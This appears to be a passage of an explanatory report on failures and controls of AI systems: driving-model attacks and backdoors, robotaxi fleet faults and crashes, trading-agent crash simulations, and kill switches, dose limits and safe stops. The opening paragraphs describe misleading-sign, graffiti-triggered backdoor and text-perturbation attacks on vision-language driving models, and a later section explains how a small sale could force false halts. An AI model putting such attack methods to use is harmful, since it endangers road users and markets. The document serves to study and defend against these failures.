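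In most of the image tests, the model's answer also had no effect on what it saw next. A simulated drone tested this feedback better. The drone had to choose between landing on a clear roof and one covered in debris. It always chose the clear roof when there was no sign, but when the debris-covered roof had a misleading sign, it chose that roof in 92% of flights, even though its height and viewing angle changed as it descended.

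*Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains why errors may spread more easily when a vision-language model drives the car. In a conventional self-driving car, detection and planning are separate programs, and engineers can check what passes between them. A vision-language model handles sensor data and driving decisions in one set of internal calculations, which leaves fewer places to check for errors.

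The same paper examines backdoors, a form of data poisoning in which a model behaves normally until a particular trigger appears, in this case graffiti. The attacker would have to tamper with the model or its training data, which is much harder than putting up a sign. But every car with that model would have the same hidden weakness, and ordinary road tests would be unlikely to reveal it unless a test car happened to pass the trigger.

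*ReasonBreak* (2026) considers text that reaches a driving model directly, for example through a faulty language interface, instead of through the camera. It assumes the attacker can only scramble words, change capital letters or introduce character errors, without changing the meaning or adding new instructions. The attacker aims to make the model reason differently or choose a worse path. Accidental errors in the text could have a similar effect.

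### Whether such an attack has caused a crash on a public road

There is no well-documented case of investigators tracing a crash on a public road to a deliberately altered sign, a spoofed sensor or text planted in the scene. The main experiments used closed roads, a car park, simulations or small robots. The lack of known cases is weaker evidence of safety than it might seem, because some attacks would be much harder to detect afterwards than others. An altered sign may still be standing when the police arrive, and flooding a lidar sensor leaves a recognisable pattern that investigators can look for if the company keeps its raw recordings, but text on a removable display could be gone within seconds.

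Anyone who only wants to cause a crash has easier methods, such as throwing a rock. Sato and colleagues suggest that someone might attack the driving technology to damage public trust in it. They told companies that use lidar in automated cars about their results before publishing them.

A roadside attack can kill, but it normally affects only the cars that drive past it. To endanger a whole fleet at once, an attacker would need to compromise something the cars share, such as their driving model.

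## Driving failures without an attacker, and faults shared by a whole fleet

The cars in a robotaxi fleet can also fail together without an attacker, because they all run the same software. In autumn 2025 a routine update made Waymo cars drive past stopped school buses, and that December many of the company's cars blocked streets in San Francisco during a power cut. The sensors apparently worked in both cases, and the errors came later, when the software predicted what others would do, chose a manoeuvre or waited for a person to help. An earlier fatal crash is the most detailed example of a car detecting a pedestrian and still hitting them.

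### The pedestrian death in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona. The software was driving, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents, used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash in its report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

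Radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was nearly 110 m away and travelling at 44 mph (71 km/h). The software allowed braking of up to 7 m/s², which could have stopped the car in about 28 m.

But the software never identified a person crossing the road. It calculated an object's speed and direction from the object's earlier positions, which it discarded every time it reclassified the object. It then either treated the object as stationary or assumed it would follow a typical path, such as a traffic lane for a vehicle.

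| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between the two |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
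| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The software planned to steer around her 1.5 seconds before the collision, but 0.3 seconds later there was no longer room. The car then did nothing for one second. Uber was worried about false alarms and had programmed this delay before emergency braking so that the car could check the hazard or the operator could take over, but the operator got no warning during it. When the delay ended, the car could not avoid the collision within its braking limit, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to soften an impact. It sounded an alarm and began to slow gently 0.2 seconds before hitting her at 39 mph. If it had braked at 7 m/s² as soon as it recognised the emergency, it would have hit her at roughly 18 mph, ignoring the time the brakes take to build up force.

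Uber had also switched off the emergency braking that Volvo builds into the car. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, because she was looking towards her phone and could probably have avoided the crash or reduced its force by watching the road. It also criticised Uber for doing too little about operators' tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works.

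Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions after a reclassification and to brake hard even when a crash is unavoidable. Today's robotaxis are far more capable than this test system, so the crash is weak evidence of how often they would make the same error. But the rest of Uber's Volvo test fleet was running the same software that evening, so any of those cars could have responded the same way.

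### The update that sent cars past school buses

In Texas, as elsewhere in the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, because children may be crossing. Human drivers often break this rule, but one driver's habit of doing so does not spread overnight to thousands of others.

Waymo's cars have a feature that keeps them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. On August 20, 2025, the company released software with a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on to clear the road. The feature had not caused this behaviour before the update. Waymo explains the fault in its recall filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), *Part 573 Safety Recall Report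 25E084* (2025).

The update reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and the first known incident was on September 22. Waymo linked the fault to 12 traffic citations but no collisions. Its engineers found the cause in October and installed a correction on all 3,067 affected cars between November 5 and 17. By the time Waymo announced the recall in December, the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 violations. WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* reports that in one of them, a student had just crossed in front of the car and was still in the road when it drove past the bus.

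Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the Austin school district counted five more violations in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software. Some of these cars may not have received the update yet.

NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes an incident in Austin on January 12, 2026. An empty Waymo car stopped correctly for a school bus, then sent a query to a remote worker in Michigan about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus. The software may have needed help with something it should have recognised, but a person gave the wrong answer. Waymo could therefore have corrected the original fault completely and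 still had more violations.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the correction had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that the inquiry covers 2,895 cars and that most of the incidents took place after Waymo said the correction was complete. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026. NHTSA has not yet published its findings, so it is unclear how many of the later violations came from the software and how many from remote workers.

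### A thousand cars that need help at once

On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's robotaxis stood at junctions with hazard lights flashing until the company suspended its service, which resumed a day later, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026).

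Waymo's cars are designed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day. But a car sometimes requests confirmation from a remote worker before it crosses. So many cars did this at once that requests piled up, and the waiting cars added to the traffic jams. This backlog was probably a bigger problem than any failure to detect the lights, which a photo caption in Fortune (2025) reports for one car.

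Such a queue can grow quickly. Suppose 1,000 cars each send one request every two hours, or 500 an hour in total, and ten workers can each answer one a minute, or 600 an hour. Then a power cut raises the rate to two requests per car per hour, or 2,000 an hour in total. After ten minutes, about 200 cars are standing still, and a new request has to wait about 20 minutes.

The queue stops growing only when so many cars are stuck that the rest send no more than 600 requests an hour. At two requests per car per hour, 300 cars are then moving and 700 are waiting. If the company doubled the number of workers, 600 cars could keep moving. Halving the number of requests each car sends would have the same effect and be much easier during an emergency. After the power cut, Waymo chose to give its cars more information about regional outages so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively.

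Lost connections may have made the stoppage worse. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out mobile networks and that Waymo had about 1,000 cars in the city. A car without a connection can't request help, however many workers are available. Waymo attributes the delays to the backlog and does not mention lost connections, so it is unknown how much they contributed. Stanford CIS, a research centre on law and technology, points out that some robotaxis were blocking others. A remote worker who deals with each car separately may tell one to move before the car blocking it has moved.

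Nobody appears to have died because of the blocked streets. An earthquake could cut power and mobile service in the same way, but with far more people needing ambulances. Philip Koopman, an autonomous vehicle specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argued after the power cut that regulators should demand proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake.

On April 1, 2026, police in Wuhan, China, said that a "system malfunction" had stopped more than 100 robotaxis operated by the technology company Baidu, but gave no details. *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that some passengers were afraid to get out because their cars had stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides. No injuries were reported. A bad update, a failed server or a lost connection would each fit the public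 facts, so it isn't possible to say whether perception was involved.

### Flooded roads and closed lanes

In 2026 Waymo filed four more recalls for faults in how its cars drive. The table lists them with the school-bus recall and gives the likely source of each error.

| Recall filed | Cars | What the cars did | Likely source of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Drove on past stopped school buses | Prediction and planning |
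| May 2026 | 3,791 | Slowed for flooded roads but did not stop | Planning |
| July 2026 | 3,871 | Entered freeway construction zones | Perception, planning or both |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Entered closed freeway lanes | Not yet public |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Did not stay stopped for police hand signals | Losing track of an officer hidden from view |

The flood fault is the clearest example of a car detecting a hazard correctly and then making a bad decision. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), an empty Waymo car detected water that might be too deep to cross on a road with a 40 mph limit, then drove on at reduced speed. Waymo first responded by keeping its cars away from places and times with a high risk of flooding on faster roads.

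The construction zone failures were harder to fix. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six cases in Phoenix in April where cars failed to recognise signs closing a ramp and drove past them. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars responded to closures. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones into closed lanes. They had failed to recognise the construction zone, given more weight to avoiding other hazards, or both. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, updated the software in June and resumed freeway driving on June 25.

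*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that cars entered closed lanes eight more times between October 1 and November 6, and that three more did so on November 9. Another car briefly drove onto the shoulder to overtake police who were deliberately slowing traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" and banned them from the state's freeways. Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that none of the closed-lane incidents caused a collision or injury and that Waymo was still working on a permanent fix.

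The recall for police signals did follow a collision. A car had obeyed an officer's directions, but then something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had updated the software by November 6, before it filed the recall.

In the filings on school buses, floods and construction zones, Waymo estimated that 100% of the cars had the defect. By contrast, if a supplier ships some bad brake hoses, only the cars that received them are dangerous. Waymo's defects show only in certain situations, so most of the cars drove normally on May 18 while seven did not. As the fleet grows, more cars encounter each rare situation. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) describes a May 2025 Waymo recall that covered 1,212 cars, about a quarter of the number in November 2026.

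Shared software also lets a company correct a whole fleet quickly. Waymo corrected the school-bus software on over 3,000 cars in 12 days, and it can remove every car from freeways at once. No authority could retrain 3,000 human drivers that fast. But the company first has to discover the fault, and a correction for one kind of closed lane may not work for another.

Most of the detailed public evidence is about Waymo, which has the largest fleet in the United States, but other companies have had problems too. *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* (Hively, 2026) reports sudden stops, wrong turns and crashes as Waymo, Zoox and Tesla expand their services.

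### How a shared fault could become a catastrophe

A defective update like the one in August 2025 could harm many people at once. That update did little damage because cars rarely meet a stopped school bus and, according to Waymo, could still detect and avoid pedestrians while passing one. Suppose an update made cars brake too late on wet roads. Tests in dry weather would not reveal the fault, and the first rain over a large city could trigger it in hundreds of cars within an hour. A company that first installed the update on only 50 cars would probably find the fault after a few crashes. This precaution works less well for a fault that appears once in several million miles, because 50 cars might drive for a year without triggering it.

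Cars that lose their connection usually stop rather than drive dangerously. The harm depends on where they stop and who needs the road. In one San Francisco stoppage, overloaded remote assistance, and perhaps lost connections, left cars in the street. A car can also become an obstacle by waiting too long. *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (Clark, 2026) reports that about a dozen Waymo cars got stuck in gridlock on July 4, 2026, and some ran out of battery.

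An intruder in a fleet's servers could be worse than either, because they could use the system that delivers corrections to send a harmful update or a false map to every car, and could time it for rush hour. No public finding attributes any of the incidents described here to an intruder. The cause of the Wuhan stoppage is the least certain, because the police did not say what had malfunctioned.

### The safety record and what it leaves out

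Despite these faults, Waymo's crash record looks very good. Around the time of the school-bus recall, the company claimed its cars had 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, 91% fewer serious-injury crashes and 92% fewer crashes involving pedestrians, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. Its latest claim, Rivers reports, is 95% fewer serious crashes.

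These figures come from Waymo itself. Clark writes that the company compares its cars with average human drivers over the same distance in the same cities. This is fairer than a national comparison, because driving in central San Francisco is different from driving on an empty rural road. It does not by itself adjust for the weather, the time of day or the age of the car. The human average also includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone, so a sober and attentive driver would be a harder standard to beat. Waymo can also avoid risky roads, as it now does with freeways, while people often have to drive on them. But these differences would have to be very large to explain a gap of 80% or more.

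Crash counts without the distance driven can make robotaxis look worse than they are. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, companies reported 927 autonomous vehicle crashes to NHTSA in 12 months, and Waymo drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025. These two figures can't be combined into a meaningful crash rate because they cover different companies and periods.

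Deaths are too rare to compare driverless cars with human drivers precisely. Suppose human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million miles, which is close to the American average. An equally dangerous driverless fleet would still have a 37% chance of driving that far without one. In December 2025 Waymo reported more than 100 million driverless miles, so even a record with no fatal crashes would have been weak evidence that its cars were safer than human drivers. Injury crashes are much more common, so the figures for them are more reliable.

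A low average crash rate is even weaker evidence about a rare fault that affects every car at once. Suppose a fleet drives 200 million miles a year, and human drivers would have 40 serious crashes over that distance. With 91% fewer, the fleet has about 4. Suppose there is also a 4% chance each year that a bad update causes 100 serious crashes within an hour. That adds an average of 4 a year, so the long-run average is about 8. But there is a 66% chance that ten years will pass without the bad update, and the observed average over those years would be only about 4.

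Even counting the bad hour, this imaginary fleet has 80% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, so replacing it with human drivers would injure more people overall. Forty serious crashes spread over a year are routine for a city's hospitals, but 100 in an hour might be more than its ambulances can handle, especially if stopped robotaxis are blocking the streets.

It may also be hard to tell from a single crash whether a whole fleet shares a fault. On January 23, 2026, a Waymo car struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo reported minor injuries, and NHTSA opened an investigation. A careful human driver might have hit the child too. But if the software normally drives too fast past parked cars at school drop-off time, every Waymo car near a school poses the same risk.

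Traffic violations can reveal such a fault before anyone is hurt. Waymo's engineers found the school-bus error by investigating a rise in the number of cars passing extended stop arms. The fault had caused no collisions, so it would not have changed the crash rate.

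## Stopping an agent: trading halts, dose limits and safe stops

When people can no longer trust an agent, it needs a safe state, a condition it can fall back to without causing more harm. A trading agent can usually do this easily by no longer sending orders, which leaves its owner holding the shares. A clinical agent has to hand the patient to someone who can take over, because the patient still needs treatment after the agent stops. A self-driving car has the hardest task, because it must keep sensing the road and steering until it has stopped somewhere safe.

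All three sectors use hard limits, which software or people outside the model enforce and the model cannot override. A rule in the agent's own instructions is weaker because a model that misunderstands a situation may also misjudge whether the rule applies, and an attacker's hidden text may make it ignore the rule. A small program that compares an order's size with a fixed number has neither problem, though it protects only the systems it is connected to. It responds in a fraction of a second, whereas TradingAgents takes four minutes to reach a decision.

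### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

In 2012 the broker Knight Capital accounted for about a tenth of trading in listed American shares. On August 1 a software fault made it trade billions of dollars of shares by mistake. The SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), traces the fault back nine years.

Knight's order router split each customer order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. In 2003 Knight stopped using a router function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers. Two years later its programmers moved the counter that Power Peg used to determine when a customer's order was complete, and did not retest the function. In July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused Power Peg's software switch. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

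When the market opened on August 1, the seven servers worked correctly. On the eighth server, the switch started Power Peg, which had no working counter, so it kept sending orders for customers who already had their shares. From 212 customer orders, Knight made over 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold short another $3.15 billion. Getting rid of these positions cost it more than $460 million.

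Knight had set a $2 million position limit on the account that collected the unwanted trades, but had not connected that limit to the router. The positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so a connected limit would have stopped the orders almost at once. Senior staff watched the total rise on a monitoring screen that gave no alarm, did not display the limits and lagged when trading was heavy. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had also sent staff 97 emails that mentioned Power Peg. Nobody acted on them, because Knight had not designed the messages as alerts and staff generally did not read them.

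Knight's staff then looked for the cause while the router was still trading. They made the fault worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which started Power Peg on those servers too. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Disconnecting the router would have delayed some customers' orders, but it would have ended the losses immediately.

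Knight's trades also affected other investors. In 37 stocks, they made up more than half the volume while the price moved by over 10%. The fault involved no attacker or language model, but Wang and Saxena found similar unused code in the trading agents they audited. The published code for one of them, FinMem, includes a cautious mode for bad markets that its developers have switched off.

### Limits on orders and limits on prices

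Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the market access rule, Rule 15c3-5. The rule requires brokers to block orders that would take a customer or the broker itself past a preset credit or capital limit, and orders that look like errors because of their price or size or because they duplicate earlier ones. Since it covers customers' orders as well as the broker's own, in principle it also covers orders from a customer's AI agent. The European Union's RTS 6 regulation requires firms that trade by algorithm to run similar checks and to have a kill function that can cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders.

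A rule requiring limits does not guarantee that they work. Knight's compliance department had reviewed the firm's controls in 2011 and concluded that they satisfied Rule 15c3-5. According to the SEC, the review mostly confirmed that existing controls worked as intended and did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. That October, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million because a trading desk was using test data by mistake. The firm corrected that system but did not consider whether another system could send wrong orders for a different reason.

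Even well-connected order limits would do little against the simulated headline crash described earlier. Each of the 400 agents sells $30,000 of shares that its owner holds. No order is unusually large, none is a duplicate, and no customer exceeds a credit limit. The danger comes from the combined size and timing of the sales, and if the agents use several brokers, no broker sees the total.

Exchanges use price movements to decide when to halt trading. In the US, a system called Limit Up-Limit Down prevents individual shares from trading too far from their recent average price. In Wang and Saxena's version, a share's price may not move more than 5% from its average over the past five minutes. If it stays at that limit for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes.

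They added this pause to their simulated market and ran the fake headline 300 times, with 200 or 400 agents and all three models. The pause never started, because the agents' orders arrive over about four minutes and the average falls along with the price. If the price drops steadily from $100 to $92 in four minutes, its average over the past five minutes is $96.80, and the boundary is 5% below that, at $91.96. The price has fallen 8% without reaching the boundary, and by then the agents have nearly finished selling. In the simulation, 400 DeepSeek agents pushed the price down 8.2% with the exchange pause in place, which is close to this rough calculation.

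The trading pause did start in the simulation modelled on the 2010 crash, in which an outside program sells quickly. With 400 DeepSeek agents, the pause reduced the price fall from 17.3% to 12.9%, but the fall without agents was only 9.2%. The agents' orders stayed in the queue during each pause and were still there when trading resumed.

### Controls that act on the agents

Wang and Saxena also tested three controls that sit between the agents and the market. An order freeze blocks agents' new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp price fall within one minute, without waiting for any model to respond. A loss limit caps each agent's position at 300 shares and stops an agent from trading once it has lost 3% of a full position. A second-source rule lets agents act on a headline only if another source confirms it. The table shows the average deepest price fall with 400 DeepSeek agents.

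| Control | Fake headline | Sell program | 2010-sized crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents, no control | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents, no control | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Exchange pause | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |
| Second-source rule | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Loss limit | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Order freeze | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

The second-source rule works perfectly against the fake headline because the simulation contains no second report. In practice, a second outlet may copy the headline from the first. When the rule failed for half of the 400 agents, the headline crashed the market in 88% of runs. The rule also has no effect on agents that sell because the price is falling.

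The loss limit stops agents that have already lost money, but many agents sell after the headline before they have lost anything. With only this limit in place, 6% of the runs with the headline still ended in a crash.

The order freeze helps in all three cases because it reacts to the price fall, whatever caused it. Its effect does not depend heavily on the exact threshold. With the threshold about two-thirds higher and the loss limit also on, each shock stayed within 1.5 percentage points of its level without agents.

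The researchers who proposed the controls also tested them, in a simulated market whose normal price movements they knew exactly. A broker would have to estimate what counts as an unusual fall for thousands of shares, some of which hardly trade. The freeze also covers every agent in the simulation. If only one broker adopted it, it would protect the market only from that broker's customers' agents.

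### Stopping an agent without selling its shares

When Wang and Saxena replaced the halt with an automatic sale at the same 3% loss, the price fell by more than half after 400 of 450 shocks. Many investors would expect a loss limit to sell their shares in this way, as a stop-loss order does.

A halt removes sellers from the market, whereas each stop-loss sale pushes the price towards the limits that trigger other agents' sales. If the 400 agents sold all 120,000 of their shares in the same second, the price would fall by $48 at the simulation's price impact in calm conditions, $0.0004 per share, and it would fall further as liquidity thinned. The order freeze did not help, because the automatic stop-loss sales bypassed it. In the simulated crash the size of the one in 2010, the price collapsed in all 150 runs even with the freeze on.

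A stop-loss is reasonable for one investor whose sale hardly moves the price, but it causes problems when a broker gives the same stop-loss to hundreds of agents that hold the same share.

Halting an agent could prevent an investor from selling a share whose true value has fallen. In the simulation, when the true value fell by 8%, the price still settled within 0.1% of the new value with the freeze and the loss limit in place, and without the extra losses described earlier. But the simulated agents own their shares outright. If an agent trades with borrowed money, its broker may sell the shares once the losses grow too large, even if the agent has been stopped.

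### False halts

The order freeze can start when nothing is wrong, because agents' ordinary trades also move the price. In a calm hour, it halted 400 DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average. It halted 400 Gemini agents 2.4 times, because they tend to buy after small dips. At ten minutes a halt, the Gemini agents could be unable to trade for 24 minutes of every hour. The higher threshold reduced their halts to 1.5 an hour.

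An attacker could cause false halts on purpose. Under the simulation's price rule, a single sale of 400 shares would lower the price by about 16 cents, enough to reach the lower threshold. Someone with $40,000 of this thinly traded stock could freeze every agent for ten minutes. The attack would be hard to prove because selling 400 shares is legal, though it would require a far larger sale in a heavily traded stock.

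A ten-minute delay costs most retail investors little. It would cost more for a firm whose agents make money by always being ready to buy, and the rest of the market would lose some of its buyers. Freezing only sales would keep those buyers in the market, but it would also prevent anyone with a good reason to sell from doing so.

### A switch for the whole market

Financial authorities are considering whether somebody should be able to stop AI agents across the whole market at once. Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England raised this in *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), a speech she gave in June 2026 at a European Central Bank conference in Portugal. She argued that AI had become more capable so quickly that regulators should expect further surprises, and asked whether rules that treat all trading technology alike are still sufficient. The Business Times reports that the options under study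 include circuit breakers and kill switches that would limit or halt trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown.

This was a question for research with other central banks, not a proposed rule. The Bank discussed the danger again in November 2026, in Jonathan Hall's warning and in its Financial Policy Committee's stability assessment, but does not appear to have announced such a switch.

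One difficulty is deciding which traders the switch should stop. In the simulation, the order freeze blocks the agents while value traders keep buying, which brings the price back up. Halting the whole market would stop those buyers too. An exchange would need to know which orders come from agents to halt only them. Brokers could label orders from dedicated agent accounts, such as Robinhood's, but orders from a home-made agent trading through an ordinary account would have no label.

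Some firms may also be unable to stop their own models. Wang and Saxena cite a survey by the information company Wolters Kluwer in which 72% of American banks lacked kill switches for AI models or procedures for reporting their failures. That figure covers all kinds of AI at banks, so it is weak evidence of how many trading agents lack a switch.

### Dose limits and pharmacists

Hospitals had hard limits on drug doses long before AI agents. Doctors enter prescriptions into order-entry software, which can compare each dose with a permitted range and refuse one that is far too high. A pharmacist then reviews the prescription and can hold it until the doctor answers a question. Some pumps that deliver drugs into a vein also have a maximum dose. Wang and Saxena cite evidence that order entry with dose checks reduces medication errors, and they recommend putting agents' orders through the same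 checks instead of writing the limits into a prompt.

Suppose an agent means to prescribe 5 mg of warfarin but writes 50 mg. Order-entry software with a dose limit can block the order without any information about how the agent chose the dose. But it would accept 5 mg even if the agent had based that dose on another patient's blood test. More detailed checks adjust the allowed range for the patient's weight or kidney function, but a mistaken note about the kidneys could cause errors in both the agent's dose and the allowed range.

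Dose limits also cannot correct an omission. If an agent tells a patient with a severe asthma attack to see a doctor tomorrow, it has not ordered anything that the software could block. Detecting this error requires a separate check on the patient, such as a rule that sends anyone with certain symptoms or test results to a clinician, whatever the agent advises.

Many order-entry checks produce only a warning, which the doctor can dismiss. If most warnings are false, doctors have good reason to dismiss them quickly. A stricter check can protect fewer patients. Suppose, for example, that a hospital has 10,000 drug orders a day, 10 of them dangerous.

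| | Warning for any unusual dose | Block on extreme doses only |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous orders flagged | 9 | 5 |
| Harmless orders flagged | 500 | 10 |
| Share of flags that doctors dismiss | 90% | None |
| Dangerous orders stopped | About 1 | 5 |

The warning flags almost every dangerous order, but more than 98% of its flags are false. If doctors dismiss nine in ten flags without distinguishing true ones from false ones, the warning stops only about one dangerous order. The block misses half of the dangerous orders but stops the ones it finds. Each of its ten false alarms may delay treatment for a patient who needs an extreme dose, so somebody must be available to authorise the dose.

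An agent could make the warnings even weaker. If the software requires a reason before it accepts an unusual dose, a language model can easily write a plausible one. A warning that an agent can answer by itself is not a hard limit, so the hospital would have to send these warnings to a person.

A pharmacist checks many prescriptions and, unlike the software, can call the patient or notice that a drug makes no sense for the diagnosis. But pharmacists are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to trust software too readily.

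### When a clinical agent has to stop

If the hospital discovers that its agent has been giving bad advice and switches it off, patients whose doses the agent was managing will still need their medicine. For those on warfarin, neither stopping the drug nor continuing the last dose is safe for every patient. Stopping suddenly could lead to a dangerous blood clot, while continuing the last dose could cause bleeding if the agent had set it too high.

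A safe handover needs a clinician who has agreed to take the patient, an instruction for what to do until the clinician takes over, and a record of what the agent has already done. The record is easy to overlook, but if it omits a drug the agent ordered a minute before the shutdown, the clinician may order the drug again.

The handover also needs enough people. In the earlier example, the hospital group's agent handles 10,000 encounters a day, or about 420 an hour. If a clinician needs ten minutes for each, the group needs 70 clinicians at once to replace it. With fewer, it would have to choose which patients can wait. Waymo's remote workers faced a similar queue of cars during the San Francisco power cut. If many hospitals use the same model, they will all need extra clinicians on the same day and can't borrow them from one another.

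A hospital could reduce the problem by switching off only part of the agent. The agent might no longer start new treatments but still remind patients about tests, or it might keep working only for patients whose condition has been stable for months. This is safe only if the hospital knows which part is faulty.

### Bringing a car to a stop

A minimal risk condition is a stopped position that lowers the risk of a crash, and a minimal risk manoeuvre is the movement that takes the car there. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, notes that, despite the name, the industry standard requires only a stable stop, and the risk need not be the lowest possible.

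The car can brake in its lane or pull over. Braking in the lane requires less information, but the car behind may hit it, and passengers may be stranded in fast traffic, as happened in Wuhan. On a motorway, pulling over is better for everyone, but the car has to determine where it is, whether the space beside it is free, and whether anyone is in the way. If it is stopping because its sensors have failed, it may be unable to determine any of these things.

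A trading agent's orders can be frozen without any understanding of the market, but a car has to interpret its surroundings to stop safely. Cars can be built with simpler backup equipment for stopping, such as a second set of sensors with its own computer and power supply. This helps if the main sensors fail, but not if the software misinterprets what has just happened, as a robotaxi's did in San Francisco in 2023.

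### The Cruise crash

On the evening of October 2, 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi also hit her, stopped, and then dragged her while trying to pull over. Cruise (2024) published an investigation it had commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Koopman combined the two firms' timelines.

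| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The pedestrian enters the crossing against the signal |
| −5.3 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane, while it continues to accelerate |
| −4.7 | Oncoming traffic makes her stop in the Nissan's lane |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her |
| −0.8 | She enters the robotaxi's lane, 6.6 m ahead of it |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi's software commands it to brake and steer |
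| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h) |
| 1.78 | It comes to a stop on top of her |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over |
| 5.8 | A check on its wheels makes it slow down |
| 8.8 | It stops for good, after dragging her about 6 m |

After hitting a pedestrian, a Cruise robotaxi stopped for a twentieth of a second, then pulled over, dragging her 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. If it had stayed still, she would still have had serious injuries from two collisions, but she would not have been dragged. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* lists three errors that Exponent identified. The software did not detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of the car had hit her, and was wrong about the car's own position. It classified the crash as a side impact, in which case pulling over would have been sensible.

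A camera on the left side showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software did not recognise them as belonging to a person. The car's own body blocked much of the lidar's view around the bumper. Exponent found no broken hardware and no software malfunction in the narrow sense, so a test for faulty parts would not have prevented the crash. It also acknowledged that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and not driven on without checking.

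The car stopped because her body made one of its wheels spin, and a simple check detected this and slowed the car. The software still had not recognised that anyone was underneath. Without the check, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet (30 m). Like the order freeze, the check worked because it responded to an abnormal measurement without needing a correct explanation for it.

Koopman recommends that a car not move after a collision until it has accounted for everyone nearby, including anyone underneath. It could also wait briefly for a remote worker. Cruise's remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, about three seconds after it first stopped, but it was already moving again. Koopman suggests that criticism of robotaxis for blocking traffic may have encouraged Cruise to design cars that cleared the road quickly. This is plausible, but the investigation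 did not examine Cruise's design decisions.

Waiting would also create risks. A car that has hit a plastic bag on a motorway might stay in a fast lane until someone answers, which could take a long time during a large power cut or network failure. Waiting makes most sense after a low-speed impact in a city, where someone may be under the car and other drivers have time to stop.

The investigation has limits as a source. Quinn Emanuel mainly examined what Cruise had told regulators, did not interview the regulators, and left safety engineering to others. Parts of Exponent's analysis are blacked out. Koopman advises readers to assume that both documents present Cruise as favourably as possible.

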